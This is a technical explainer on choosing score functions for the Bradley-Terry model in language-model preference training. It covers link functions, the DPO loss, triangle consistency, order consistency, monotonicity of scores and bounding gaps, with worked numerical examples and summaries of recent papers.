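# Choosing a score function for the Bradley-Terry preference model

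## What the Bradley-Terry model requires of a score

The Bradley-Terry model is a statistical model of pairwise comparison. It assigns each item a number and uses the numbers of two items to calculate the probability that a judge prefers one to the other. Ernst Zermelo first described it in the late 1920s, for chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists applications including journal citations, wine tasting and font selection, with large language models among the more recent.

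For language models, the items are responses to a prompt. A person, or sometimes another model, reads two responses and picks one, called the chosen response. The other is the rejected response. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The chosen response suggests an apology and a new deadline, while the rejected one suggests saying "you were busy" and leaving the professor to deal with it.

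Developers can use such pairs to train a reward model, a separate network that outputs only a number for each response. They can also train the language model on the pairs directly, but then they have to choose how to compute that number from the language model's own probabilities. The Bradley-Terry model does not fully determine this choice.

### Two forms of one formula

In the original form each response has a strength, a positive number p. The preference probability, meaning the modelled chance that the judge prefers response 1 to response 2, is response 1's share of the total strength:

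P(1 over 2) = p1 / (p1 + p2)

A response of strength 3 beats a response of strength 1 three times in four. (The letter p stands for a strength here. Strengths need not add up to 1.)

The form that language-model developers use replaces the strength by its logarithm, the score s, so that p = e^s. Substitute this into the formula, then divide the numerator and the denominator by e^s1:

P(1 over 2) = e^s1 / (e^s1 + e^s2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s1 − s2)) = σ(s1 − s2)

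Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. The strengths 3 and 1 become the scores 1.10 and 0, and σ(1.10) is again 0.75. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) goes through the same algebra for reward models.

The odds in favour of response 1 are p1/p2, which equals e^(s1 − s2), so each point of score difference multiplies the odds by about 2.72. Odds also multiply along a chain. If a judge prefers A to B at 2 to 1 and B to C at 3 to 1, the model gives odds of 6 to 1 for A over C. As Hamilton and colleagues explain, I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the Bradley-Terry model follows from this multiplication rule. Real judges' preferences may not follow the rule, and for some data no score fits.

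### What the link function must satisfy

The link function turns a score difference into a preference probability. (Statisticians often use "link function" for the inverse of this function.) The Bradley-Terry model uses σ, which is one of many possible link functions.

*Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies* (Jerdee and Newman, 2023) states the conditions for a link function f applied to a difference d. The function must increase with d, because a better competitor wins more often. It must approach 1 for very large d and 0 for very negative d. It must also satisfy f(−d) = 1 − f(d), because the probability of losing is one minus the probability of winning. Setting d = 0 gives f(0) = 1/2, so evenly matched competitors each win half the time.

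*Learning when to rank* (Morel-Balbi and Kirkley, 2025) sets a looser second condition, that the values of f must lie between 0 and 1, whether or not they reach either end. This allows Jerdee and Newman's own extension, in which pure chance decides a fraction α of all contests. An infinitely good player then still loses with probability α/2.

Several functions pass even the strict test. Replacing σ with the cumulative normal distribution gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit data very similarly. The models rest on different assumptions about annotators. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, suppose that every response has a true value and that each annotator compares two responses after adding a personal bias to each value. This gives the Bradley-Terry formula if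 the difference between the biases follows a logistic distribution, and the Thurstone formula if it follows a normal distribution.

The conditions also leave the steepness of the curve open. For any positive constant β, the function σ(βd) meets all of them, with slope β/4 at zero. Preference training uses such a constant, and the arithmetic is the same whether we treat it as part of the link function or as a multiplier on the score.

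### What is left for the score

All of these conditions apply to f. They require only that the score be a number. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) defines the model with a score that can be any function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a real number. The score can be negative or greater than 1, and it doesn't have to be bounded.

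The Bradley-Terry model does not require the score to be bounded. The link function keeps the preference probability between 0 and 1, and strengths are positive because they are exponentials of the scores. Restricting the score to a fixed interval is therefore a choice about training, and it limits how close the preference probability can come to 0 or 1.

The score is not even unique. Add the same constant c to both scores and the difference does not move:

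(s1 + c) − (s2 + c) = s1 − s2

Adding a constant c to both scores multiplies both strengths by e^c, and this factor cancels. The constant can differ between prompts if judges only compare responses to the same prompt. In that case, a score of 5 on one prompt and a score of 2 on another can't be compared to tell which response is better. Statisticians who want unique scores must choose a convention. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley set the average score to zero, and Zeng and colleagues point out that fixing the score of a single reference option is enough.

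Shift invariance lets one drop any term in the score formula that depends only on the prompt, even one that would be hard to compute. A term that depends on the response, such as its length, has to stay.

Doubling every score keeps the responses in the same order but doubles the differences, so it changes every preference probability other than 1/2. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used only to pick the best response just needs to get the order right, so any increasing transformation of the true score will do. The sizes of the differences matter when training on the Bradley-Terry formula itself, because they enter the loss.

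### The training loss

Call the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one the gap. Under the model, the probability of the judge's actual decision on a pair is σ(gap). If the decisions are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of these terms, and maximum likelihood selects the scores that make the product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. Each pair then contributes

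loss = −log σ(gap) = log(1 + e^−gap)

The loss has to take the logarithm of each probability before averaging. Suppose one set of scores gives the judge's decisions on two pairs probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and another set gives 0.5 and 0.5. The average probability is the same, but the likelihoods are 0.0099 and 0.25, so the loss is much lower for the second set.

The table shows how the loss changes with the gap. The last column is the rate at which the loss falls as the gap grows, which equals 1 − σ(gap), the probability that the model still gives to the wrong decision.

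| Gap | Preference probability | Loss | Fall in loss per unit of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.002 | 6.002 | 0.998 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The gradient of the loss is nearly constant when the rejected score is far above the chosen score, and it shrinks as the chosen score moves further ahead. It never reaches zero, because the loss approaches zero without reaching it at any finite gap. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so raising the chosen score by one point reduces it as much as lowering the rejected score by one point. It also falls when both scores drop, provided the rejected score drops further.

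### Where the numbers come from in a language model

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learn" and "-ing", for instance). At each step it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, conditional on the prompt and on the tokens so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

π(y|x) = π(y1|x) × π(y2|x, y1) × … × π(ym|x, y1, …, ym−1)

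Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, log π(y|x), with one term per token. No term can be above zero, so each additional token lowers the sum or leaves it unchanged. Long responses therefore tend to have very small probabilities, regardless of their quality.

The symbol π stands for the policy, a reinforcement learning term that here means the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses. The policy has usually gone through two stages before preference training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from prompts paired with good responses, written by experts or by a stronger model, and the loss for each response is −log π(y|x). This is the same loss as in pre-training, except that, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes, developers leave out the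 prompt tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model only on good examples. Preference training also shows it rejected responses to steer away from, but risks moving the policy far from what it had already learned. Developers often keep a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, called the reference model π_ref, for comparison. Reinforcement learning methods use π_ref in a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from it. Some scores for direct training include π_ref, and others do not.

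### How developers measure the result

Researchers usually evaluate a preference-trained policy by its win rate, which is how often a judge prefers its responses to those of a fixed baseline model. Comparisons of score functions often use the same two benchmarks, both with a language model as the judge.

AlpacaEval 2, as described in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), compares a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives a probability that the evaluated model's response is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. The weakness of this measure is that it depends on response length. The baseline's win rate against its own standard responses fell to 22.9% when Dubois and colleagues told it to be concise, and rose to 64.3%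 when they asked for as much detail as possible.

Their remedy is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from which model wrote the response, how much longer the response is than the baseline's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length term to zero estimates the win rate the model would have had if its responses were as long as the baseline's. The same manipulation moved this length-controlled win rate only between 41.9% and 51.6%, and the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a large public site where people vote on pairs of responses, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The correction matters when choosing a score because scores differ in how they treat length, and a raw win rate can rise merely because the policy has learned to write more.

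ArenaHard (in full, Arena-Hard-Auto) has fewer and harder prompts. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, filtered 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500, selecting for qualities such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The judge compares each model's responses with those of the baseline, GPT-4-0314. It rates each pair twice on a five-point scale, with the order swapped the second time, which makes 1,000 judgments per model. Li and colleagues then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the judgments, this time with whole language models as the competitors, and report each model's win rate against the baseline.

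Both figures measure how often one judge prefers a model's responses to those of one baseline. A 40% win rate on AlpacaEval 2 is not equivalent to a 40% win rate on ArenaHard, and even two results on the same benchmark are comparable only if they used the same judge and baseline.

### An example pair, and three questions

One invented pair of responses to a single prompt is enough to show how scores differ. The logarithms are natural logarithms.

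| | Tokens | log π | log π_ref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | 20 | −16 | −20 |
| Rejected response | 10 | −10 | −11 |

The simplest candidate for a score is log π, which makes the strength of a response its probability under the policy. The gap is −16 − (−10) = −6, which gives a preference probability of 0.002 and a loss of 6.002, as in the first row of the earlier table. Log π meets the Bradley-Terry model's requirements for a score, but it contradicts the judge almost completely on this pair. Meeting those requirements is therefore not enough to make a score good, so choosing one depends on three further questions.

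The score should increase with the quantity that training is meant to raise. The score log π increases with the probability of the response, so training that widens the gap between the chosen and rejected scores makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A formula with a misplaced sign or an unsuitable transformation can fail this requirement.

Calling a score order-preserving means little unless we specify the ordering. The score log π ranks responses by total probability. The rejected response is half as long as the chosen one and about 400 times as probable, so log π ranks it higher. But the chosen response is more probable per token, so a score that preserved the per-token ordering would rank the chosen response higher, as the judge did.

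**Is the score's range limited?** The score log π can never exceed zero, but it has no lower limit. The gap between the chosen and rejected responses' scores can therefore grow without limit as training pushes the rejected response's probability towards zero.

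## Checking that a score preserves the preference ordering

The score log π was much higher for the rejected response in the example pair than for the chosen one. Another formula might rank them correctly, but no score can match some sets of judgments, so this section covers that case first. It then gives two checks for a particular score: whether a transformation changes the order of responses or only the distances between them, and whether training on a comparison raises the winning response's score.

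### Whether any score can fit

Suppose judges compare three responses to the same prompt. They prefer A to B with probability 0.8 and B to C with probability 0.7. The odds are 4 to 1 and 7 to 3, and their logarithms, the log-odds, are 1.386 and 0.847. In the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a preference equal the difference between the two scores, and differences add up:

sA − sC = (sA − sB) + (sB − sC) = 1.386 + 0.847 = 2.234

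Log-odds of 2.234 correspond to a probability of 0.903 (both figures are rounded). Under the model, the first two probabilities fully determine this value for A over C.

The same condition has a symmetrical form. Write f(A, B) for the log-odds that A beats B, so that f(C, A) = −f(A, C). Then a score can fit only if

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0

*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this sum the curl of the triangle and proves that a score exists exactly when the curl is zero for every triangle. The addition above shows that if a score exists, every curl is zero. For the converse, we can give any one response, say C, a score of 0 and give every other response its log-odds against C. In the example, A then has a score of 2.234 and B has a score of 0.847. Because every curl is zero, the difference between any two of these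 scores is the log-odds of that pair.

The table keeps the first two probabilities and varies the third.

| A over C | Log-odds | Curl | Ordering | Does a score fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.944 | −0.711 | A, B, C | No |
| 0.903 | 2.234 | 0 | A, B, C | Yes |
| 0.75 | 1.099 | 1.135 | A, B, C | No |
| 0.40 | −0.405 | 2.639 | None | No |

When A beats C with probability 0.75, the judges' preferences give a consistent ordering of A, then B, then C, but the preference for A over C is too weak for any score to fit all three probabilities. At 0.40, C beats A with probability 0.6, so the preferences form a cycle and there is no ordering. Every cycle violates the triangle condition, but so do some preferences with a consistent ordering, such as those at 0.75.

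Pooled preferences can form a cycle even if no single judge's preferences do. If three judges rank the responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Pooling their labels produces a cycle in which each preference has probability 2/3.

The condition also depends on the link function. In the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which uses the normal curve, the same two probabilities require a probability of 0.914 for A over C. A small violation may therefore mean that the link function is slightly wrong, but a probability of 0.75 for A over C fits neither model.

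Checking the condition on real data is difficult. The probabilities have to be estimated, and with 100 judgments per pair the curl of 1.135 has a standard error of about 0.40, which is small enough to distinguish the curl from zero. With 20 judgments per pair the standard error is about 0.90, which is too large. Preference datasets rarely have anywhere near 20 judgments per pair. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that annotators typically compare each response only once, so a set of N responses yields N/2 comparisons and no triangles.

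Pukdee and colleagues offer a check on how the data was produced instead. If the chosen response and the rejected response come from two separate sources, each sampled independently once the prompt is fixed, then a score always fits. It is the logarithm of a ratio:

s(x, y) = log( p+(y|x) / p−(y|x) )

Here p+ is the probability that the "good" source produces y, and p− is the probability that the "bad" source does. A response that the good source produces four times as often as the bad source does gets a score of log 4 = 1.39. Conversely, if a score fits, we can conclude only that some pair of independent sources would give the same preference probabilities, since the actual data may have come about differently.

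One warning sign for developers is a chosen response written by editing the rejected one. The two responses are then not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry model may be misspecified. They also mention standard statistical tests of conditional independence, but expect these to be hard to apply to high-dimensional data such as text.

### What a fit recovers when no score fits

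Training still produces scores when the triangle condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss selects the scores whose preference probabilities are closest to the judges' probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the extra average loss from predicting the scores' probabilities instead of the judges', and weight each pair by how often it appears in the data.

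For three responses, we can work out the result by hand. If each response has its own free score, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. We assume that the judges compare the three pairs equally often.

| Pair | Judges | Fit | Judges (cycle) | Fit (cycle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.729 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.629 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
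| A over C | 0.75 | 0.821 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

In the first case, the fit misses every probability by 0.07 but gets the order right. In the second, it puts A above C although the judges prefer C, and it rates B and C as equal although the judges prefer B by 0.7 to 0.3. Its scores agree with 57% of judgments, counting ties as half, while ranking the responses A, B, C would agree with 63%. The loss measures how accurate the probabilities are, so for cyclic preferences, minimizing it may not give the most accurate ranking.

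The fitted scores also depend on how often each pair is compared. If nobody ever compares A with C, the fit reproduces 0.8 and 0.7 exactly and predicts 0.903 for the missing pair, whatever the judges would have chosen. Two datasets from the same judges can therefore produce different scores just because they contain different pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues tested their account on synthetic data with 16 items and known scores. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, one that satisfied the Bradley-Terry model and one that did not. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from 0.242 to 0.098 in the first set and from 0.253 to 0.073 in the second. The average error in the preference probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 in the first set, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 in the second, where even the best-fitting scores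 do not give the correct probabilities.

A larger model doesn't solve this either. Wills and colleagues split the excess loss of Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used preference-training method, into a part that shrinks as the model's capacity grows and a part that depends on the average squared curl of the preferences. Under additional assumptions that keep the quantities bounded, they also prove a lower bound on the excess loss that is proportional to that average. The bound applies to every score formula because it comes from subtracting one score from another.

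They connect loss to order through an inequality. Let the accuracy of a score be the proportion of judgments whose direction it predicts, with half credit for ties. Then

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

where both sides compare the score with the best possible predictor, which need not use scores at all. An excess loss of 0.0002 guarantees accuracy within two percentage points of the best. An excess of 0.02 guarantees only 20 points. For the cycle in the table the excess loss is 0.085, so the inequality allows a shortfall of 41 points, and the actual one is 13. Low excess loss therefore ensures a nearly correct ordering, but a high excess loss may or may not come with a bad one. The fit in the first case has an excess loss of 0.013 and no mistakes in its ordering.

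The General Preference Model handles cyclic preferences by replacing each response's single score with a vector. It computes the log-odds for a pair of responses from their two vectors, using a formula that changes sign when the vectors swap places. In two dimensions, with vectors (a1, a2) and (b1, b2), one such formula is a1b2 − a2b1. Three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees then form a cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 0.70. The Bradley-Terry model is the special case in which each vector is (s, 1), since the formula then reduces to s1 − s2. With the more general model, there may be no best response, and a policy has to be trained against some opponent or mixture of opponents. The model also doesn't address how to compute a score from a language model's own probabilities.

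### What a transformation changes

Now suppose the Bradley-Terry model does hold, with true scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Cubing the scores gives 8, 1 and 0, which preserves the order and the gap between B and C but widens the other gaps.

| Pair | From scores 2, 1, 0 | From cubes 8, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.731 | 0.999 |
| B over C | 0.731 | 0.731 |
| A over C | 0.881 | 0.9997 |

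Both columns satisfy the triangle condition, as any set of scores must, so that check can't reveal the transformation, but the loss can. If judges prefer A to B with probability 0.731, the true scores give an average loss of 0.58 on that pair. The cubes give 1.88, because they predict that A is nearly certain to win, while judges choose B more than a quarter of the time.

A strictly increasing transformation of the scores preserves their order, but only adding a constant also preserves every preference probability. Squaring is increasing only for positive scores. For example, it turns −3 and 1 into 9 and 1, which reverses their order. Log-probabilities are all negative, so squaring them ranks the least probable response highest.

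When the transformation is part of the training formula, training can often undo it. For example, if judgments favor the chosen response at odds of 4 to 1, the score log π gives the lowest loss when that response is four times as probable as the rejected one. With 2 log π, the loss is lowest when it is twice as probable, and with ½ log π, when it is 16 times as probable. The fitted preference probability is 0.8 in all three cases, but the policies differ, which matters because people will use the policy.

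### Order consistency

The paper by Sun and colleagues is the conference version of their work on the Bradley-Terry model, and it turns their point that the right order can be enough into a formal condition, order consistency. A learned score ŝ is order-consistent with the true score s if, for any two responses with different true scores,

(ŝ1 − ŝ2)(s1 − s2) > 0

For any two responses, the difference in ŝ must have the same sign as the difference in s. Equivalently, ŝ must be a strictly increasing function of s. This requirement also covers responses to different prompts, but the Bradley-Terry loss can't enforce it across prompts when annotators only compare responses to the same prompt.

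Nobody observes the true scores, so Sun and colleagues work with labels. They assume that the probability of an annotator labeling a pair correctly is 0.5 when the two responses are equal and increases with the difference between their true scores. Annotators are then right more often than wrong on every pair of unequal responses, so the ordering that agrees with the most labels is the true one, and an ordering that agrees with almost as many should be almost right.

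They make this precise with a bound. Suppose the learned ordering agrees with the labels on at least 1 − δε of pairs, where δ is below 1 and ε is below 0.15. Suppose also that, on all but a proportion κ of pairs, annotators are correct with probability at least √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε. Then the learned ordering agrees with the true one on at least

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of pairs. Put in some numbers and the bound turns out to be weak. If the learned ordering disagrees with a proportion m of the labels, the best choice of ε and δ gives 1 − 4√m − κ. To guarantee anything better than a coin flip, m has to be below 1.6%, even with κ at zero. The cleanest labels in the paper's own experiments are about 5% wrong, so even a perfect ordering would disagree with 5% of them, and the bound would then guarantee about 11%. The argument from the majority of labels survives this, but the bound doesn't say how well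 a reward model trained on realistic labels will rank responses.

The Bradley-Terry loss is one of several options if the goal is to preserve order. Sun and colleagues note that it aims for accurate probabilities as well as accurate order, which may be a harder problem. They propose instead an ordinary classifier that predicts whether a single response, seen without its partner, was chosen or rejected, with its log-odds used as the score. This loss is pointwise, whereas the Bradley-Terry loss is pairwise. If the classifier is wrong about 5% of chosen responses and 5% of rejected ones, its scores misorder at most 10% of pairs.

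The classifier estimates how likely a response is to win against a typical opponent. If responses A, B and C have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and each faces the other two equally often, A wins 80.6% of its comparisons, B 50% and C 19.4%. The log-odds of winning are 1.42, 0 and −1.42. They preserve the order of the true scores, but the gap between A and B grows from 1 to 1.42.

A classifier that fits win frequencies can misrank responses that face unequal opponents. Suppose B only meets C, and A only meets a response with a score of 3. Then B wins 73% of the time and A wins 27%, so the classifier ranks B above A. The Bradley-Terry loss doesn't have this bias because it accounts for the opponent's score.

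Sun and colleagues ran experiments with two Gemma models, one LLaMA-3 model and fine-tuned versions of all three, using prompts from Anthropic's datasets on helpfulness and harmlessness. An existing open-source reward model stood in for human annotators. The researchers trained a neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss and two classifiers, one a neural network and the other built from decision trees. They then used each of the three to pick the best of 500 responses and checked the pick with the open-source reward model. In total, they ran more than 12,000 setups.

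The classifiers generally did better. With 40,000 comparisons, their performance fell less as the share of wrong labels rose from 5% to 38%, although the Bradley-Terry model was ahead when fewer than 10% were wrong. With noise fixed, the classifiers also stayed ahead as the number of comparisons varied from 5,000 to 40,000. The simulated annotators made mistakes according to the logistic function, as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, so a wrong link function can't explain why that model did worse. Picking the best of 500 depends only on order, so the experiments couldn't have shown any advantage from more accurate probabilities.

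Sun and colleagues also found that comparing responses to different prompts gave better reward models than comparing responses to the same prompt, especially when the two responses to a prompt were of similar quality. Responses to different prompts tend to be further apart in score, so annotators make fewer mistakes. The longer version of the paper includes a calculation of how accuracy depends on this spread. If the scores of responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution, about 67% of labels are correct when the standard deviation of the scores equals the scale of the annotators' noise, and about 84% when the variance of the scores is ten times larger. It is less clear whether people can compare responses to different prompts as accurately as the simulated annotator, which scores every response on one scale. A person would have to decide, for example, whether a good poem is better than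 a good tax calculation.

### How large the gaps need to be

Learned scores are never exact, and their errors can reverse the order of items with close scores. Pukdee and colleagues use the rule that two items are ordered correctly if the error in their score gap is smaller than the true gap. For example, an error of 0.2 can reverse a true gap of 0.1 but not a true gap of 1.

An increasing transformation of the true scores can make their ordering easier to learn. In one experiment, Pukdee and colleagues replaced the true scores of the 16 synthetic items with evenly spaced ones in the same order, at least 0.125 apart. A model trained on comparisons generated from the new scores ranked the items more accurately, especially when data was scarce. But they could change the true scores only because they generated the comparisons themselves. Developers who collect judgments from people can't make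 close responses easier to tell apart, and transforming the learned scores after training would stretch the errors along with the gaps.

The pattern of comparisons matters too. Pukdee and colleagues define connectivity roughly as how well the compared pairs constrain the score differences that the evaluation tests. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on a fifth set of pairs from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions.

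| Training data | Average gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest gaps but does better on the test than both safety datasets, whose comparisons are less relevant to it. Four datasets can't establish a general rule, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test used prompts like its own. Still, large gaps on the training data don't prove that the ordering is correct on other data.

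### When order is enough

If a reward model is used only to pick the best of several responses, the scores 2, 1, 0 and 8, 1, 0 lead to the same choice.

Cubing the scores preserves the order of the responses but can change how policies compare on average score. Suppose one policy always gives response B, and another gives A half the time and C half the time. If A, B and C score 2, 1 and 0, both policies average 1. Cubing makes the scores 8, 1 and 0, so the first policy still averages 1 but the second averages 4. Reinforcement learning maximises the average score, so when a policy can only do better on some prompts by doing worse on others, the spacing between scores determines which prompts it does well on.

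The spacing between scores also matters when training weighs the score against a penalty for moving away from the reference model. With a penalty weight of 1 on the Kullback-Leibler divergence from π_ref, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^s. Suppose the three responses are equally probable under the reference model.

| Response | Probability with scores 2, 1, 0 | Probability with cubes 8, 1, 0 |
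|---|---|---|
| A | 0.665 | 0.999 |
| B | 0.245 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.090 | 0.0003 |

The first policy still gives B a quarter of the time, and the second almost never does. Sun and colleagues write that a monotone transformation won't affect the result of optimisation, giving sampling-based methods as one example. That isn't true here, or for direct training on preference pairs, where the loss depends on the sizes of the gaps between scores.

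The sizes of the gaps between scores are harder to learn than the order of the scores. Moving a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the gap by 0.04, while moving it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. Judgments on lopsided pairs therefore provide little information about the size of the gap. Sun and colleagues conclude that comparisons should be between responses that are fairly close in reward. Annotators mislabel these pairs most often, so using them helps with learning the sizes but makes each label less reliable about the order.

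### Whether winning a comparison raises a response's score

The checks so far apply to scores after training. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues, 2025) shows that when judges prefer y to z, training often fails to raise the score of y and lower the score of z. The researchers trained six Llama models with DPO on UltraFeedback and recorded the scores of the chosen and rejected responses before and after each training step. Both scores rose at some steps and fell at others. The base models did somewhat better than the instruction-tuned versions, though not reliably.

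They call the property that failed monotonicity and distinguish several kinds. Pairwise monotonicity means that the gap between y and z increases. Individual-score monotonicity means that the score of y rises and the score of z falls. Individual-probability monotonicity means that the probability π(y|x) rises and π(z|x) falls.

The gap is safe, at least locally. Start from parameters at which the training loss has a minimum, and add the comparison "y beats z" with a very small weight ε. Bareilles and colleagues show that the gap then changes by approximately

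ε × (rate at which the loss falls with the gap) × gᵀH⁻¹g

where g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the model's parameters and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. The first two factors are positive for the Bradley-Terry loss. The last is positive if H is positive definite, meaning that the loss curves upwards in every direction, and g is not zero. So the gap grows. The result covers DPO, but leaves out some other losses. One of these, IPO, pulls every gap towards a fixed target, so an additional win can shrink a gap that is already larger. The condition on H is also less innocent than it looks, because large networks usually have directions in which the loss is flat.

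The individual scores have no such protection. A single gradient step shows why. Let gy and gz be the gradients of the two scores. The step moves the parameters in the direction gy − gz, so for a small step and some positive constant c:

change in score of y = c(|gy|² − gy·gz)

change in score of z = c(gy·gz − |gz|²)

change in gap = c|gy − gz|²

The last expression can't be negative, but the first can be if the gradients point in similar directions and the score of z is the more sensitive of the two. Lowering the score of z then also lowers the score of y. If the score of y is more sensitive instead, both scores may rise. The winner's score can't fall while the loser's rises, since that would shrink the gap.

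Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, give an example that needs no neural network. The score of a response is β1x1 + β2x2, where x1 and x2 are fixed features of the response and β1 and β2 are learned weights. (These have nothing to do with the β that multiplies the score.) Response a has features (1, 0), b has (2, 0), and c has (0, 1). A judge prefers a to b. Starting from weights of zero, one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives these scores:

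| Response | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| a (won) | 0 | −0.05 |
| b (lost) | 0 | −0.10 |
| c (not compared) | 0 | 0 |

The gap between a and b has increased, as it should. But the only way to put a above b is to make β1 negative, which lowers both scores. Response c, which nobody looked at, now ranks above a, which just won. Fageot and colleagues worry that people who notice such effects will stop reporting their honest preferences.

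The problem comes from sharing parameters between responses. Fageot and colleagues prove that the plain Bradley-Terry model, where every response has its own free score and a mild pull towards zero, is monotone for individual scores, meaning that a win can't lower the winner's score. But this model can't generalise, so a response that never appears in the data keeps a score of zero. They then identify a class of features, called diffusion embeddings, that allow generalisation and keep the guarantee. For example, a video's total score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score for the video itself. A win then counts towards both scores and can't lower the winner's total.

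Arbitrary features don't usually have this property. In tests with 2 to 15 items and 1 to 15 random features, Fageot and colleagues found that the property was likely to hold when there were many features per item, and much less likely when items outnumbered features. Adding a separate feature for every item helped. Language models are an unfavourable case because they have vastly more possible responses than parameters.

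For models in general, Bareilles and colleagues find a sufficient condition for individual-score monotonicity at a minimum. The condition is that, in a matrix with one row and one column for every possible response, each diagonal entry is at least as large as every other entry in its row. They consider this highly unlikely to hold for a language model, which is a reasonable guess. But monotonicity can hold even when the condition fails, so their training runs are better evidence that monotonicity fails in practice.

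### A score that rises with likelihood

The score formula is still correct, since log π increases with π(y|x) by definition. But training can lower the probability of the chosen response even as the loss falls. In the example pair, suppose log π falls from −16 to −17 for the chosen response and from −10 to −13 for the rejected one. The gap improves from −6 to −4 and the loss falls from 6.002 to 4.018, but both responses become less probable, and the lost probability goes to responses outside the pair. Wills and colleagues make the same point about their accuracy measure for DPO, which improves when the ratio of probabilities shifts toward the preferred response, whether or not that response becomes more probable.

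We can check whether a score rises with likelihood by differentiating it with respect to the probability. For example, the score p(1 − p), where p is the mean token probability, increases up to p = 0.5 and then decreases. Lowering p from 0.8 to 0.6 would raise the score from 0.16 to 0.24, so a loss that rewards a higher score for the chosen response would make that response less probable. Changing the dataset or learning rate would not fix this, because the problem is in the formula.

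The derivative check applies to one response at a time. Even if a score increases with each response's likelihood, it can rank two responses in a different order from their likelihoods. This can happen with the log-ratio score, which subtracts each response's own reference log-probability, and with length normalisation, which divides by each response's token count.

The chosen response may or may not become more likely during training, depending on the model's parameters and the other data. Developers can't tell from the loss alone, because any two runs with the same score gaps have the same loss. They need to record log π separately for the chosen and rejected responses, preferably on held-out pairs.

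## Deciding what to bound and how tightly

The score log π can fall without limit during training. Imposing a bound seems an obvious remedy, but a developer might want to bound any of four quantities.

| Quantity | Without a deliberate bound | What would bound it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference probability | Always between 0 and 1 | The link function σ |
| Score | Can be any real number | The score formula |
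| Gap at which the loss is lowest | Infinite if all labels agree | The loss |
| Reward used in reinforcement learning | Can be any real number | A transformation of the reward model's output |

The first needs no further attention. Bounding each of the other three changes training differently, as the gradient of the loss shows.

### The gradient of the loss

With the multiplier β included, the loss on a pair is −log σ(β·gap). Without β, the loss falls at a rate of 1 − σ(gap), which equals σ(−gap). With β, the gap becomes β·gap, the chain rule contributes a factor of β, and the gap contributes the difference between the gradients of the two scores:

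gradient of loss = −βσ(−β·gap) × (gradient of chosen score − gradient of rejected score)

The size of the first factor, βσ(−β·gap), is the weight that training gives to the pair. It depends only on the gap and lies between 0 and β. The second factor depends on the score formula and the model.

The weight falls to 1% of its upper limit when β·gap = log 99 ≈ 4.6. This requires a gap of 4.6 if β = 1, but about 46 nats if β = 0.1 (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). With log π as the score, a gap that large means the chosen response is about 9 × 10¹⁹ times as probable as the rejected one.

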